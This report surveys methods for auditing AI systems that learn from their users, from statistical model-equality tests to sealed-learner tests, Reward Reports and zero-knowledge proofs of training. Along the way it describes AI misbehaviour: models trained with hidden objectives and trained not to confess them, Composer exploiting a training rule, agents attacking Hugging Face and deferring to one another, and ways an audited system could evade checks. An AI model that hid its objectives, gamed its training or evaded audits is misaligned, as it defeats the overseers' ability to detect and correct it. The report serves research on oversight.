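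### Does an interface still serve the same model?

For language models, researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a company runs the model it claims to run. A company that hosts an open model such as Meta's Llama may compress it to save money, or fine-tune it, without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for such changes by comparing a sample of the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

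Their test needs a measure of how similar two texts are, such as the number of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets of answers is then

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the measured difference between them is close to zero. To judge whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the difference. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4 percent, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically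 from those of Meta's released weights.

A difference does not prove that a provider is cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that even a reputable provider's copy of the same model can look quite different because it runs on different software. The test also often misses small changes. Its statistical power stayed below 20 percent, and was usually near 5 percent, for compressed versions of smaller models.

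*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that takes only one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among several answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test is meant to use fewer queries and be harder for a provider to evade.

These methods need a trusted copy of the predictor, which outsiders don't have if it is secret. But a reviewer can save the service's answers from one day and compare later answers with them. The comparison shows whether the service has changed since that day, but not whether it was ever the system the developer described.

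### What repeated tests reveal

Suppose a reviewer runs such a test every week with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In a year without any updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent. Lowering the rate to 0.1 percent per test reduces the yearly chance to about 5 percent, but the reviewer then needs more queries to detect small changes.

A confirmed change shows that the system was updated at some point between two tests. Weekly tests date updates precisely enough for a chatbot that changes every few months. But Cursor has released versions of Composer as often as every five hours. At that rate, there could be about 33 releases between weekly tests, and the reviewer would see only that something had changed. If a model changes slightly every day, comparing each week's answers with the previous week's may reveal nothing, so the reviewer should also keep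 comparing new answers with the oldest saved ones.

A/B tests make it harder for a reviewer to tell when an update took effect. If a new version goes to 5 percent of users, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 independently assigned test accounts receives it. The reviewer might then date the update to the general release, weeks after the developer began learning from people who used the new version.

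Repeated tests can show that a service changed, but not why. The developer may have retrained it on users' reactions, but new instructions, a stricter safety filter or cheaper hardware can also alter the answers. Regular testing could have shown when OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update took effect, but it would not have revealed the new training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

Knowing the date of a change is useful because a reviewer can ask the developer about it or check whether users' behaviour shifted afterwards. An unchanged test result is harder to interpret, since a flexible model's answers can change a great deal on queries the reviewer never sends.

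### Systems that learn between queries

The guarantees from manipulation-proof auditing, private evidence and hidden queries all concern classifiers that give yes-or-no answers and do not learn during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues expect their method to extend to other kinds of output, but it would still not cover predictors that learn during the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that one-time audits are inherently limited and call for continuous ones.

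Yan and Zhang's second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If a recommender detects that a user is losing interest in cooking videos, it should answer the same query differently next month. Requiring it to keep its old answers would prevent it from learning, but a regulator who allowed new answers would lose the guarantee.

Canaries go out of date for the same reason. If a routine update changes 2 percent of a predictor's answers and the auditor collected 50 canaries before the update, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one will no longer match, which would make an honest developer look as if it had altered its answers.

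The developer could freeze one version during the audit and label every answer, including those to ordinary users, with a version number. The auditor would have to check those labels, with internal access or through a cryptographic commitment to the model. The result would apply only to the frozen version, and the auditor could not observe how the system learns.

Yan and Zhang note that their approach can measure any property that depends only on the model and its inputs. Whether a learning algorithm rewards the model for changing people is not such a property, so even a perfectly honest audit could not tell apart the two video apps with identical click probabilities.

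## What could a reviewer check with partial access to the training process?

Without revealing any code, a developer could tell a reviewer which of the two video apps it runs by stating in one sentence whether training counts a user's clicks in later months. The six questions below bear most directly on manipulation risk, and a reviewer could confirm each answer from the developer's records.

| Question for the developer | Record that would confirm the answer |
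|---|---|
| Does data gathered after release enter training? | Sources and dates of the data in each training run |
| Does a prediction get credit for later events? | A sample of training examples, with the time of every event that affected the score |
| Do long-term user metrics decide which version stays? | Records of all live comparisons, including the versions that lost |
| Does the predictor see its own past outputs? | The full list of inputs, with real examples |
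| How often does the predictor change? | A deployment log with a date and a digital fingerprint for each version |
| Does the developer withhold some predictions as a control? | The random assignment of users, with outcomes for both groups |

If no data from after release enters training, and no live test decides between versions, the predictor can't improve its score by changing its users. It could still manipulate people through habits learned from older data. New data can also enter indirectly, such as when a chatbot's answers end up on web pages that its developer later collects. The record should list the data the developer discarded too, since Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls because training discarded the examples that contained them.

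The period over which a prediction is scored determines whether training can reward slow changes in users. A reviewer could pick 100 videos that the app displayed on 1 March and ask for the resulting training examples. If every event used to compute the scores happened within minutes of the display, training gave no direct credit for visits in April. The reviewer should also ask whether the scores include estimates, because a second model that predicts each user's future value would introduce a long horizon even if every recorded event is immediate.

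Live comparisons between versions can act as an outer loop of training, so the reviewer needs to see the versions that staff rejected as well as those they chose. The records should show which metric staff used for each choice, how long the test ran, and whether each user stayed on one version throughout.

A predictor that sees its earlier outputs and what people did next can learn how it affects them. Hiding those outputs from a recommender is hardly possible, because a viewing history consists largely of videos it recommended. Hiding them would not be enough either. In the prisoner's dilemma Krueger and colleagues designed, the learner often cooperated when they added an outer loop, even though it observed nothing, not even its own previous move.

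Frequent updates let a feedback loop repeat more times and make test results go out of date sooner, but frequent updates alone are not evidence of an incentive.

A control group lets someone measure the predictor's influence, though it doesn't change what the learner gains either. In the retraining language app, 70 percent of experienced users finish the course, and 66 percent would finish without the forecast's influence. With about 2,100 experienced users in each group, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The control group also provides μ, the effect of users' history alone, which a reviewer needs to tell the retraining app from the steering one.

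The reviewer has to consider the answers together. The simulated news recommenders learned only from immediate clicks, so their developer could have truthfully said that credit was assigned "per prediction", even though an outer loop rewarded the recommenders for shifting their audience.

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a standard document for statements of this kind, which developers would write before deployment. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned it into a document that the developer keeps updating for as long as the system runs. Despite the name, they intend it for any system retrained on data from its own use.

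A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details of the system, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Its questions cover most of the table above. Developers state the planning horizon, how they collect and filter data, and how often and why they retrain. They also list any metrics they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, which should reveal the measures used in A/B tests. No question is specifically about a control group.

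The last section contains a changelog, where the developer records each change and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the main difference from model cards, which are short summaries of a finished model. A changelog might catch problems like one described in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). Around 2017, Facebook's feed began to weight emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes, which amplified emotional posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weights or drop them.

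Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. The report's questions included how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and whether Meta measured performance by metrics such as conversation length. Conversation length matters for manipulation risk because a chatbot scored on it is rewarded for keeping people talking.

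A Reward Report gives a reviewer specific claims to check against the records, but its weakness is that the developer fills it in, so an unchecked report is only the company's word. A developer that releases a version every five hours also can't write a thoughtful entry for each one. It could instead log changes to the objective, the data sources and the launch rules, which happen much less often than changes to the parameters.

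### Running a sealed learner in toy environments

Documents can be incomplete, so a reviewer may prefer to watch the learning algorithm at work. Krueger and colleagues suggest using their small tests to compare learning algorithms and diagnose which ones tend to reveal incentives to change people. They had the code of every learner they tested. With training access, a reviewer could extend the idea to a secret algorithm:

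1. The reviewer writes toy environments, which are small programs that take in a prediction and return an outcome and the next case. In some of them, predictions affect later cases. Each of these has a twin in which predictions have no effect.
2. The developer packs its learning algorithm, including any outer loop, into a sealed program that the reviewer can't open.
3. The developer runs this sealed learner many times in each environment, with different random starting points.
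4. The developer returns only the learner's behaviour, such as the list of its predictions.
5. The reviewer compares the behaviour with that of known learners, some myopic and some steering, in the same environments.

In the guessing test, a guess above 0.5 for y₂ benefits the learner only if the variance of y₁ is larger than about 0.25. The reviewer could set that variance to 0.1 in one environment and 4 in another. A learner that guesses above 0.5 only in the second environment is responding to the incentive. If it guesses above 0.5 in both, the cause is probably something else, such as a badly chosen starting value.

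The reviewer could also vary the delay before a prediction takes effect. If the learner exploits effects that arrive after 5 rounds but ignores those that arrive after 50, it probably assigns credit over a period somewhere between 5 and 50 rounds. The reviewer could use this result to check the developer's answer about credit without reading the code.

The reviewer needs many runs because the same code can behave differently by chance, as it did with Q-learning. If a learner fails in 5 percent of its runs, the reviewer needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

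A learner's behaviour alone reveals some details that its developer may want to keep secret. If the learner uses plain gradient descent, a reviewer can work out its learning rate from the size of each correction. A developer might therefore agree to give reviewers only a summary, such as the share of guesses above 0.5.

The most obvious technical difficulty is scale. A recommender that ranks millions of videos can't take a two-number guessing problem as input. Its developer would have to write an adapter or shrink the network, and either step could remove the feature the test is meant to detect. A small learner may also be too weak to exploit an incentive in a realistic environment, as the less accurate learners in the news simulation seemed to be.

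For chatbots, the toy environment could be closer to real use. The reviewer could supply a small open model and simulated users, a few of whom reward harmful advice, and the developer could train the model on them using its own procedure. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users show that a model with 8 billion parameters is large enough to learn to target such users.

The developer might also substitute a harmless learner for the real one. As a partial check, the reviewer could ask the developer to repeat a past update by feeding last month's data to the sealed learner. The reviewer would then compare the resulting model's answers with those the public service gave after the real update. Requiring a close match would make substitution harder, but the sealed program could still contain both learners and switch to the harmless one when the data look artificial. Ruling this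 out would take a technical proof that the sealed learner is the one in use.

If managers choose between versions at a weekly meeting, they are running an outer loop, and the sealed program will omit it unless the developer writes their choice down as a rule, such as "keep the version with more returning users after 14 days". The rule must also run with a realistic number of versions and a realistic interval, since both affected how often Krueger and colleagues' learners failed. When staff decide by judgement, no rule will reproduce their choices, so the records of past launches are better evidence.

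Finally, a learner that passes the sealed test may still change people once it is in use. Context swapping worked well in Krueger and colleagues' small tests but not in their news simulation, so a recommender trained with it could pass the sealed test and still shift its audience.

Failures on small tests may carry over to other settings better than passes do. Population-based training failed the small tests and also caused more shift in the news simulation, but this is only one algorithm, and the same researchers ran the simulation. A regulator would have good reason to demand launch records and user data after a failed test, but only a weak reason to stop asking for them after a pass.

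### Is querying the model enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and they agree that some audits need more. These positions are compatible, but the two groups differ in how much they value each kind of evidence.

Cen and Alur point out that the same data and training procedure can produce many models that behave differently. They argue that only the trained model shows how the system in use behaves. Auditors also don't need to redesign black-box tests when the developer changes its training. Of the kinds of access they compare, Cen and Alur say that access to the training procedure arguably exposes the company's most valuable intellectual property.

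This is a good argument for audits of discrimination, where the harm is in the outputs. For manipulation risk, a test that does not depend on how the developer trains the model will miss a newly added outer loop until after users have changed. But Cen and Alur's point about multiple models, like Hubinger's about inductive bias, means a reviewer who has the training procedure still needs the trained model.

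Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests don't let auditors study components separately, so an auditor can't tell whether a chatbot's harmless answer comes from its training or from a filter that replaced a harmful one. They describe "de facto white-box" access, which protects secrets by letting auditors run any analysis on a model through an interface without being able to copy its parameters. The sealed-learner test applies a similar idea to the learning algorithm.

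Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. In the sealed test, a learner that fails in 5 percent of its runs has a 60 percent chance of passing ten in a row. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a learner is harmless, and the choice of presumption could decide the case. The runs would leave a presumption of harmlessness in place, but they would do little to help a developer who has to prove that its learner is harmless.

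### Finding a hidden objective

Experimenters can measure the value of access if they know what an auditor ought to find. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an "auditing game" with a language model that they had trained to have a hidden objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model failed.

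The result supports wider access but doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data caused the gap between the teams. Because only one team was restricted to queries, differences in the teams' skill could also explain the gap.

Sheshadri and colleagues followed up with a larger set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was also trained not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent was right in 35.5 percent of its investigations.

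The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent and did not need access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or altered internal activations helped less, and one reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent.

This doesn't contradict the 2025 game, because none of the tools gave the agent the training data. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, also often failed to use evidence that a tool had found, so better investigators might learn more from the internals.

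The results also depended on how the researchers had taught a model its behaviour. When they used documents describing the behaviour, together with the milder of two kinds of training against confession, 86.6 percent of investigations with the best tool succeeded. When they used example conversations, the tool helped much less, and its advantage largely disappeared under the stronger training against confession. An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before concluding that it has none.

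### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a neural network called a probe, which they trained to carry out an audit using only the information allowed. The lowest level of access was the model's final output alone, followed by its raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries or transcripts and the size of the probe, and trained a probe 64 times for each combination.

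They tried three audits:

- **Fairness:** The probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups.
- **Falsified answers:** The probe judged whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues call this manipulation, but it means deceiving the auditor, not changing users.
- **Lies:** The probe judged whether a language model's reply was a lie, in a setting where instructions had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive.

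The score for the last two is the probability that the probe ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Audit | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
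| Falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Access to the training process matters little for checking fairness, because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages.

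By contrast, a probe with only predictions did no better than guessing at detecting falsified answers, however many queries it had. Adding the hidden layer nearest the input improved detection even when the probe already had the later layers, probably because that layer holds information about the input that the later ones have lost. With full access, the average score was still only about 0.7. The experiment also assumed that the developer handed over genuine activations for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers to be harder than changing a prediction, but they did not test this.

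The trade-off between data and access is clearest for lies. The score averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. More data could make up for most of the missing access, but usually not all of it. Results differed a good deal between language models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

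These figures are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With the most data and full access, the score averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on kinds the probe had not seen. On one unseen kind, in which a model under pressure chooses an answer it would not normally give, the score fell to about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral, two of the three models tested. Extra data usually made the results on unseen kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

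Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. That seems right for the properties they tested, but the study varied access only to the trained model, not to the learning process. They say later work could add training data, weights, internal documents and deployment logs. Their curves don't show how many queries would replace one record of a launch decision. For some questions about learning, no number of queries would be enough, because the two video apps with identical click probabilities would answer every query the same way.

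Researchers could adapt that method to test this. They could train many small recommenders on simulated users, some with an outer loop and some without, and measure how well a probe distinguishes the two groups using outputs, update logs or comparison records.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In practice, auditors rarely choose what they can access. In summer 2026, OpenAI allowed outside researchers to investigate how its AI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms as restrictive. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

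METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms these terms and describes some more generous ones. Two of the researchers worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, but it answered requests for more data and let the researchers question nine of its staff.

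The visit was originally planned for two days. The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. An auditor with a single visit would have had to rely on the company's first selection.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers used AI agents for much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the model and plenty of computing power. METR says it can't rule out that some of the model's analysis was misleading.

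OpenAI could redact everything except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction.

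The terms of access restricted information about the learning process most. OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have explained why they followed each other's requests, but investigating this was out of scope.

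## Can a developer prove facts about training without revealing the algorithm?

A developer that lets a reviewer test a sealed copy of its learner still has to show that the copy matches the learner behind the public service. It could try to prove the match with cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs or attested hardware.

### Commitments, proofs and attested hardware

A cryptographic commitment binds a developer to a file without revealing it. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string, so the developer can't swap the file later without being noticed.

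A hash alone may not protect a short secret. Suppose the developer of a video app publishes a hash of the number of days over which a recommendation is credited for a user's clicks. An outsider could hash every number from 1 to 365 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer appends a long random number to the secret before hashing.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the developer carried out a computation correctly on committed data, without revealing anything else about the data. The developer first has to write the computation as equations. For example, training constantly divides numbers and rounds the results. In the ZkAudit system, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, developed, rounding a/c to the nearest whole number b becomes

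2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 8/3, the developer supplies b = 3 and r = 1, and both sides equal 19. The wrong answer b = 2 would need r = 7, which is too large.

A training run produces far too many equations to check one by one, so the proof system combines them into polynomials that match only if all the equations hold. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If the verifier picks one of q possible points at random, a false claim passes with probability at most d/q. If d is a million and q is around 10⁷⁶, this bound is about 1 in 10⁷⁰. The developer commits to the polynomials before learning which point the verifier picks, and uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

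Attested hardware is a processor that runs a program in a protected area of memory and signs a statement identifying the program. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false statements. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as mathematically stronger but says they still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the verifier will trust only cryptography. For fast streams of computations, such as the updates of a recommender that learns all day, it recommends proving only a sample.

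### Proving that no user's reaction entered training

Suppose the developer of a new video app claims that it never trains on how users respond to its recommendations. It could prove this as follows:

1. Before launch, the developer publishes dated commitments to its training program and dataset. A public source supplies the random numbers for training.
2. The developer trains the model from random starting values and proves that every update followed from the committed program and data.
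3. It publishes a commitment to the finished model's weights, which the last proof ties to the training run.
4. After launch, a reviewer picks recommendations that users have already seen, and the developer proves that the committed model produced them.

The dates show that users' reactions did not enter training, because the developer fixed the dataset before anyone had used the app. The proof has to cover every update from the random initial weights onward, since other data could have entered in any update it left out. If training began from an existing model, the developer would also have to account for that model's training data.

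The random numbers have to come from outside so that the developer can't choose them. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who picks the random seed can bias the model while running the training algorithm correctly. For example, it could train with 1,000 seeds and keep the model that held test users' attention longest. This would be an outer loop, but every proof about the chosen run would still be valid. Committing to fifty programs and presenting only the best one would have the same effect, so the reviewer should accept only one commitment per launch.

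Most recommenders learn from their users, so their developers can't make this claim. They could instead prove a narrower claim about each update, for example that every event used to score a recommendation happened within 30 minutes of its display.

### From saved checkpoints to zero-knowledge proofs

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an early method in which a verifier recomputes parts of the training run. The developer saves versions of the model during training and records which data led from each version to the next. The verifier then recomputes a random selection of these steps. If 1 percent of the steps are recognisably false, checking 300 steps has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a single false step among 10,000 would escape the same check 97 percent of the time.

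This method also requires the developer to show its weights and data to the verifier. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using the method to check that a developer trained only on approved data, but notes that companies may hesitate to reveal so much. The verifier rejects a step only if the recomputed weights differ enough from the recorded ones, so a forged record can pass if its weights are close enough. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), researchers later found false proofs that take little computation to produce.

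In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close these gaps. In their method, the developer commits to a random seed in advance, and the verifier tests whether saved versions of the model show the temporary overfitting that recent training data should cause. Their checks caught all known attacks from earlier work on proof-of-learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* objects that Choi and colleagues tried the attacks only one at a time.

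Zero-knowledge proofs let the developer keep its weights and data secret, but producing them takes a lot of computing. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and on a small film recommender with about a million parameters, trained on 900,188 ratings. One of their audits involves training the recommender twice, the second time with changed inputs or settings, to see how its recommendations differ. They estimated that this audit would cost $8,456, or about $4,200 per training run. At the same price per rating, a service that learned from 100 million reactions a day would pay around $470,000 a day, even with a model this small.

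Later systems handle larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proves updates to an image network with 10 million parameters, and *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) does the same for a text network with 12 million. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches 13 billion parameters by proving only fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also handles up to 13 billion, but it proves a finished model's test score instead of its training.

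| System | What the developer proves | Largest model (parameters) | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, film recommender | Training on one rating | About 1 million | 10.5 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One update on 16 examples | 10 million | 15 minutes | 130 milliseconds |
| Li and Fan | One update | 12 million | 70 seconds | 20 milliseconds |
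| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning update on one example | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The score of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Under half a second |

According to Liao and colleagues' review of earlier systems, proving updates to every parameter has worked for networks with up to tens of millions of parameters. Liang and colleagues call proving the full training of large language models prohibitively expensive. Despite its name, Liang and colleagues' own system doesn't cover how a model learned.

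Fine-tuning proofs are more promising for assessing manipulation risk, since developers usually train chatbots on users' reactions late in the process. But if every update took as long as in the table, proving a run on just 10,000 examples one at a time would take a graphics processor about 93 days. The proof also wouldn't show how the developer had trained the original model.

Rounding also complicates proofs about neural networks, because developers normally train networks with floating-point arithmetic, which is approximate. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing proof systems verify a rounded version of the computation and don't directly guarantee anything about the exact result. The paper offers a theoretical protocol that does. For now, a developer has to train and deploy the rounded model, or the proof will be about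 a different model from the one people use. In ZkAudit's tests on images, rounding reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

With attested hardware, a developer doesn't have to translate the program into equations. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol in which developers and auditors load a model, test code and data into such hardware, run a benchmark and publish the signed result. The protocol tests a finished model, but the hardware could also run training and sign hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights.

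### What a valid proof leaves open

Existing proofs of training mainly hide the weights and data. The verifier knows the training procedure, and ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture. To keep the procedure secret too, a developer could commit to a program and prove that a general-purpose machine ran it. This proof would probably take much longer to produce, since Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that how a computation is written and which proof system is used can together change proving time a thousandfold.

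Hiding the program would also make the proof less informative. The developer could prove that the program with a given hash ran correctly without revealing that it rewards a recommender for keeping users hooked. A matching hash could show that the sealed learner and the public service use the same program, but not that the program behaves the same way in both. To learn more, someone has to read the program or state a property that the developer must prove about it.

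Researchers can state fairness properties formally. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called Confidential-PROFITT that lets a developer prove it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint. But "does not reward manipulation" has no agreed formal definition, so a reviewer has to ask for narrower facts.

| Fact | Can a developer prove it? | What the reviewer still has to trust |
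|---|---|---|
| The deployed model came from the committed program and data | Yes | That the sampled recommendations represent the rest |
| Training used no reactions from after launch | Yes, with dated commitments | That no earlier version had influenced the people in the data |
| Every event that affected a score happened within 30 minutes | Yes, by checking each training example | The times in the log |
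| The predictor does not see its own past outputs | Partly, by checking the list of inputs | The description of each input |
| The version with the best result on a stated metric won | Only if a program makes the choice | That the list of candidates is complete |
| The learning algorithm does not reward manipulation | No, without an agreed definition | Someone's judgement |

Instead of proving every update, a developer could use Tan and colleagues' method to prove that a model is close to the best possible fit to its data, however many updates training took. This would distinguish the steering language app from the retraining one. The steering app uses θ = 0.2, while the best fit to the data it produces is 0.16, so its developer could not prove that the model is within 0.01 of the best fit. The retraining app's developer could, because its θ and the best fit are both 0.2. The method works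 only when training is a convex (bowl-shaped) problem, which is true of some simple risk scores but not of the neural networks behind large recommenders and chatbots.

Such a proof also depends on accurate data. A developer that changes the times in its log or leaves out inconvenient users can commit to the false log and still prove that it trained correctly on that log. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a complete audit of Twitter's recommender would have to establish that the input data are valid and were prepared correctly. They suggest using existing tools to prove that database queries and data preparation were done correctly, but those tools can't show that the original records were true.

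Whether users would endorse the way a recommender changed them is a matter of human judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show that no method can keep proofs private for all computations whose correctness depends on an outside judge or a physical test. In one of their examples, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. To check the result independently, a partner would need the molecule, and could then work out its structure.

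Privacy is possible if the outside source signs its answers, because the verifier can check the signature without repeating the question. For instance, a panel of judges could examine a sample of user histories and sign its verdicts on whether the recommender had manipulated anyone. But the panel would see the confidential histories, and everyone else would have to trust its judgement.

### A reviewer in a secure room

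If somebody has to see confidential material anyway, a developer could let a trusted reviewer read the code in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think trusted third parties are rarely practical, because the reviewer needs rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and there is often no candidate whom both sides trust. Their proofs also require expertise, though, because someone has to decide which properties the developer should prove.

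A reviewer who reads the code can also find problems that nobody thought to state as a property to prove. For example, Cursor's training program discarded examples with broken tool calls, and its model Composer learned to exploit that rule. A proof that Cursor had followed the program would still have been valid, but a reviewer might have noticed the rule and asked an engineer how the model could exploit it.

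Even in a secure room, the developer might show the reviewer code other than what it runs, or change the code after the visit. The confidentiality agreement may also prevent the reviewer from explaining the findings, so the public would have to take the conclusion on trust.

Commitments and attested hardware could fix the first two problems. The reviewer would read the training program once, compute its hash and publish it. Attested hardware would then sign that hash with every update, and the developer would prove or attest that the resulting model was the one in use. Retraining on new data would not change the hash, but changing the objective or the credit rule would, and the reviewer would then have to return. For a large recommender, this would probably be more practical than proving every update in zero knowledge, as long as the reviewer trusts the chip's manufacturer.

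If managers choose between versions in a meeting, the program's hash would not cover that choice, so the reviewer would still need the launch records and a chance to question the managers.

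## What can the law make a developer show, and what has been disclosed voluntarily?

A reviewer can read a training program only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to share it. European regulators can now make the largest platforms explain how their recommender systems work and how the platforms test them. So far, the regulators have published little about how these systems learn.

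### Why developers keep their methods secret

Developers usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would help competitors, let spammers game the system, or compromise security or users' privacy. These are all reasons not to publish a learning algorithm, but most are weak reasons to hide it from a reviewer who will keep it confidential.

A rival with a recommender's full training code could copy years of work. The data are also valuable, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that platforms have increasingly restricted access to their data to stop competing AI providers from training on it. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no ties to a rival poses much less risk. The facts that matter for manipulation risk are also seldom the ones a rival would want most. Kuaishou's engineers already publish the designs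 of their recommenders and the results of live tests. Knowing whether a click next month counts towards today's recommendation would probably be worth less to a competitor than those designs and results.

Gaming is a more serious problem with publishing these details. If spammers know that a reply counts for much more than a like, they will write posts that provoke replies. Facts about learning can also be abused, since anyone who knows when a model retrains and which reactions it counts could send fake reactions before the next update. These risks don't arise when a reviewer keeps the details private.

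Confidential review creates a security risk when the reviewer is given a copy of the model's weights, because each extra copy is another that attackers could steal. Attackers who have the weights can search for inputs that get past the model's safeguards, or remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. But the reviewer can work on the developer's own machines instead, so the security concern is mainly about where the review takes place.

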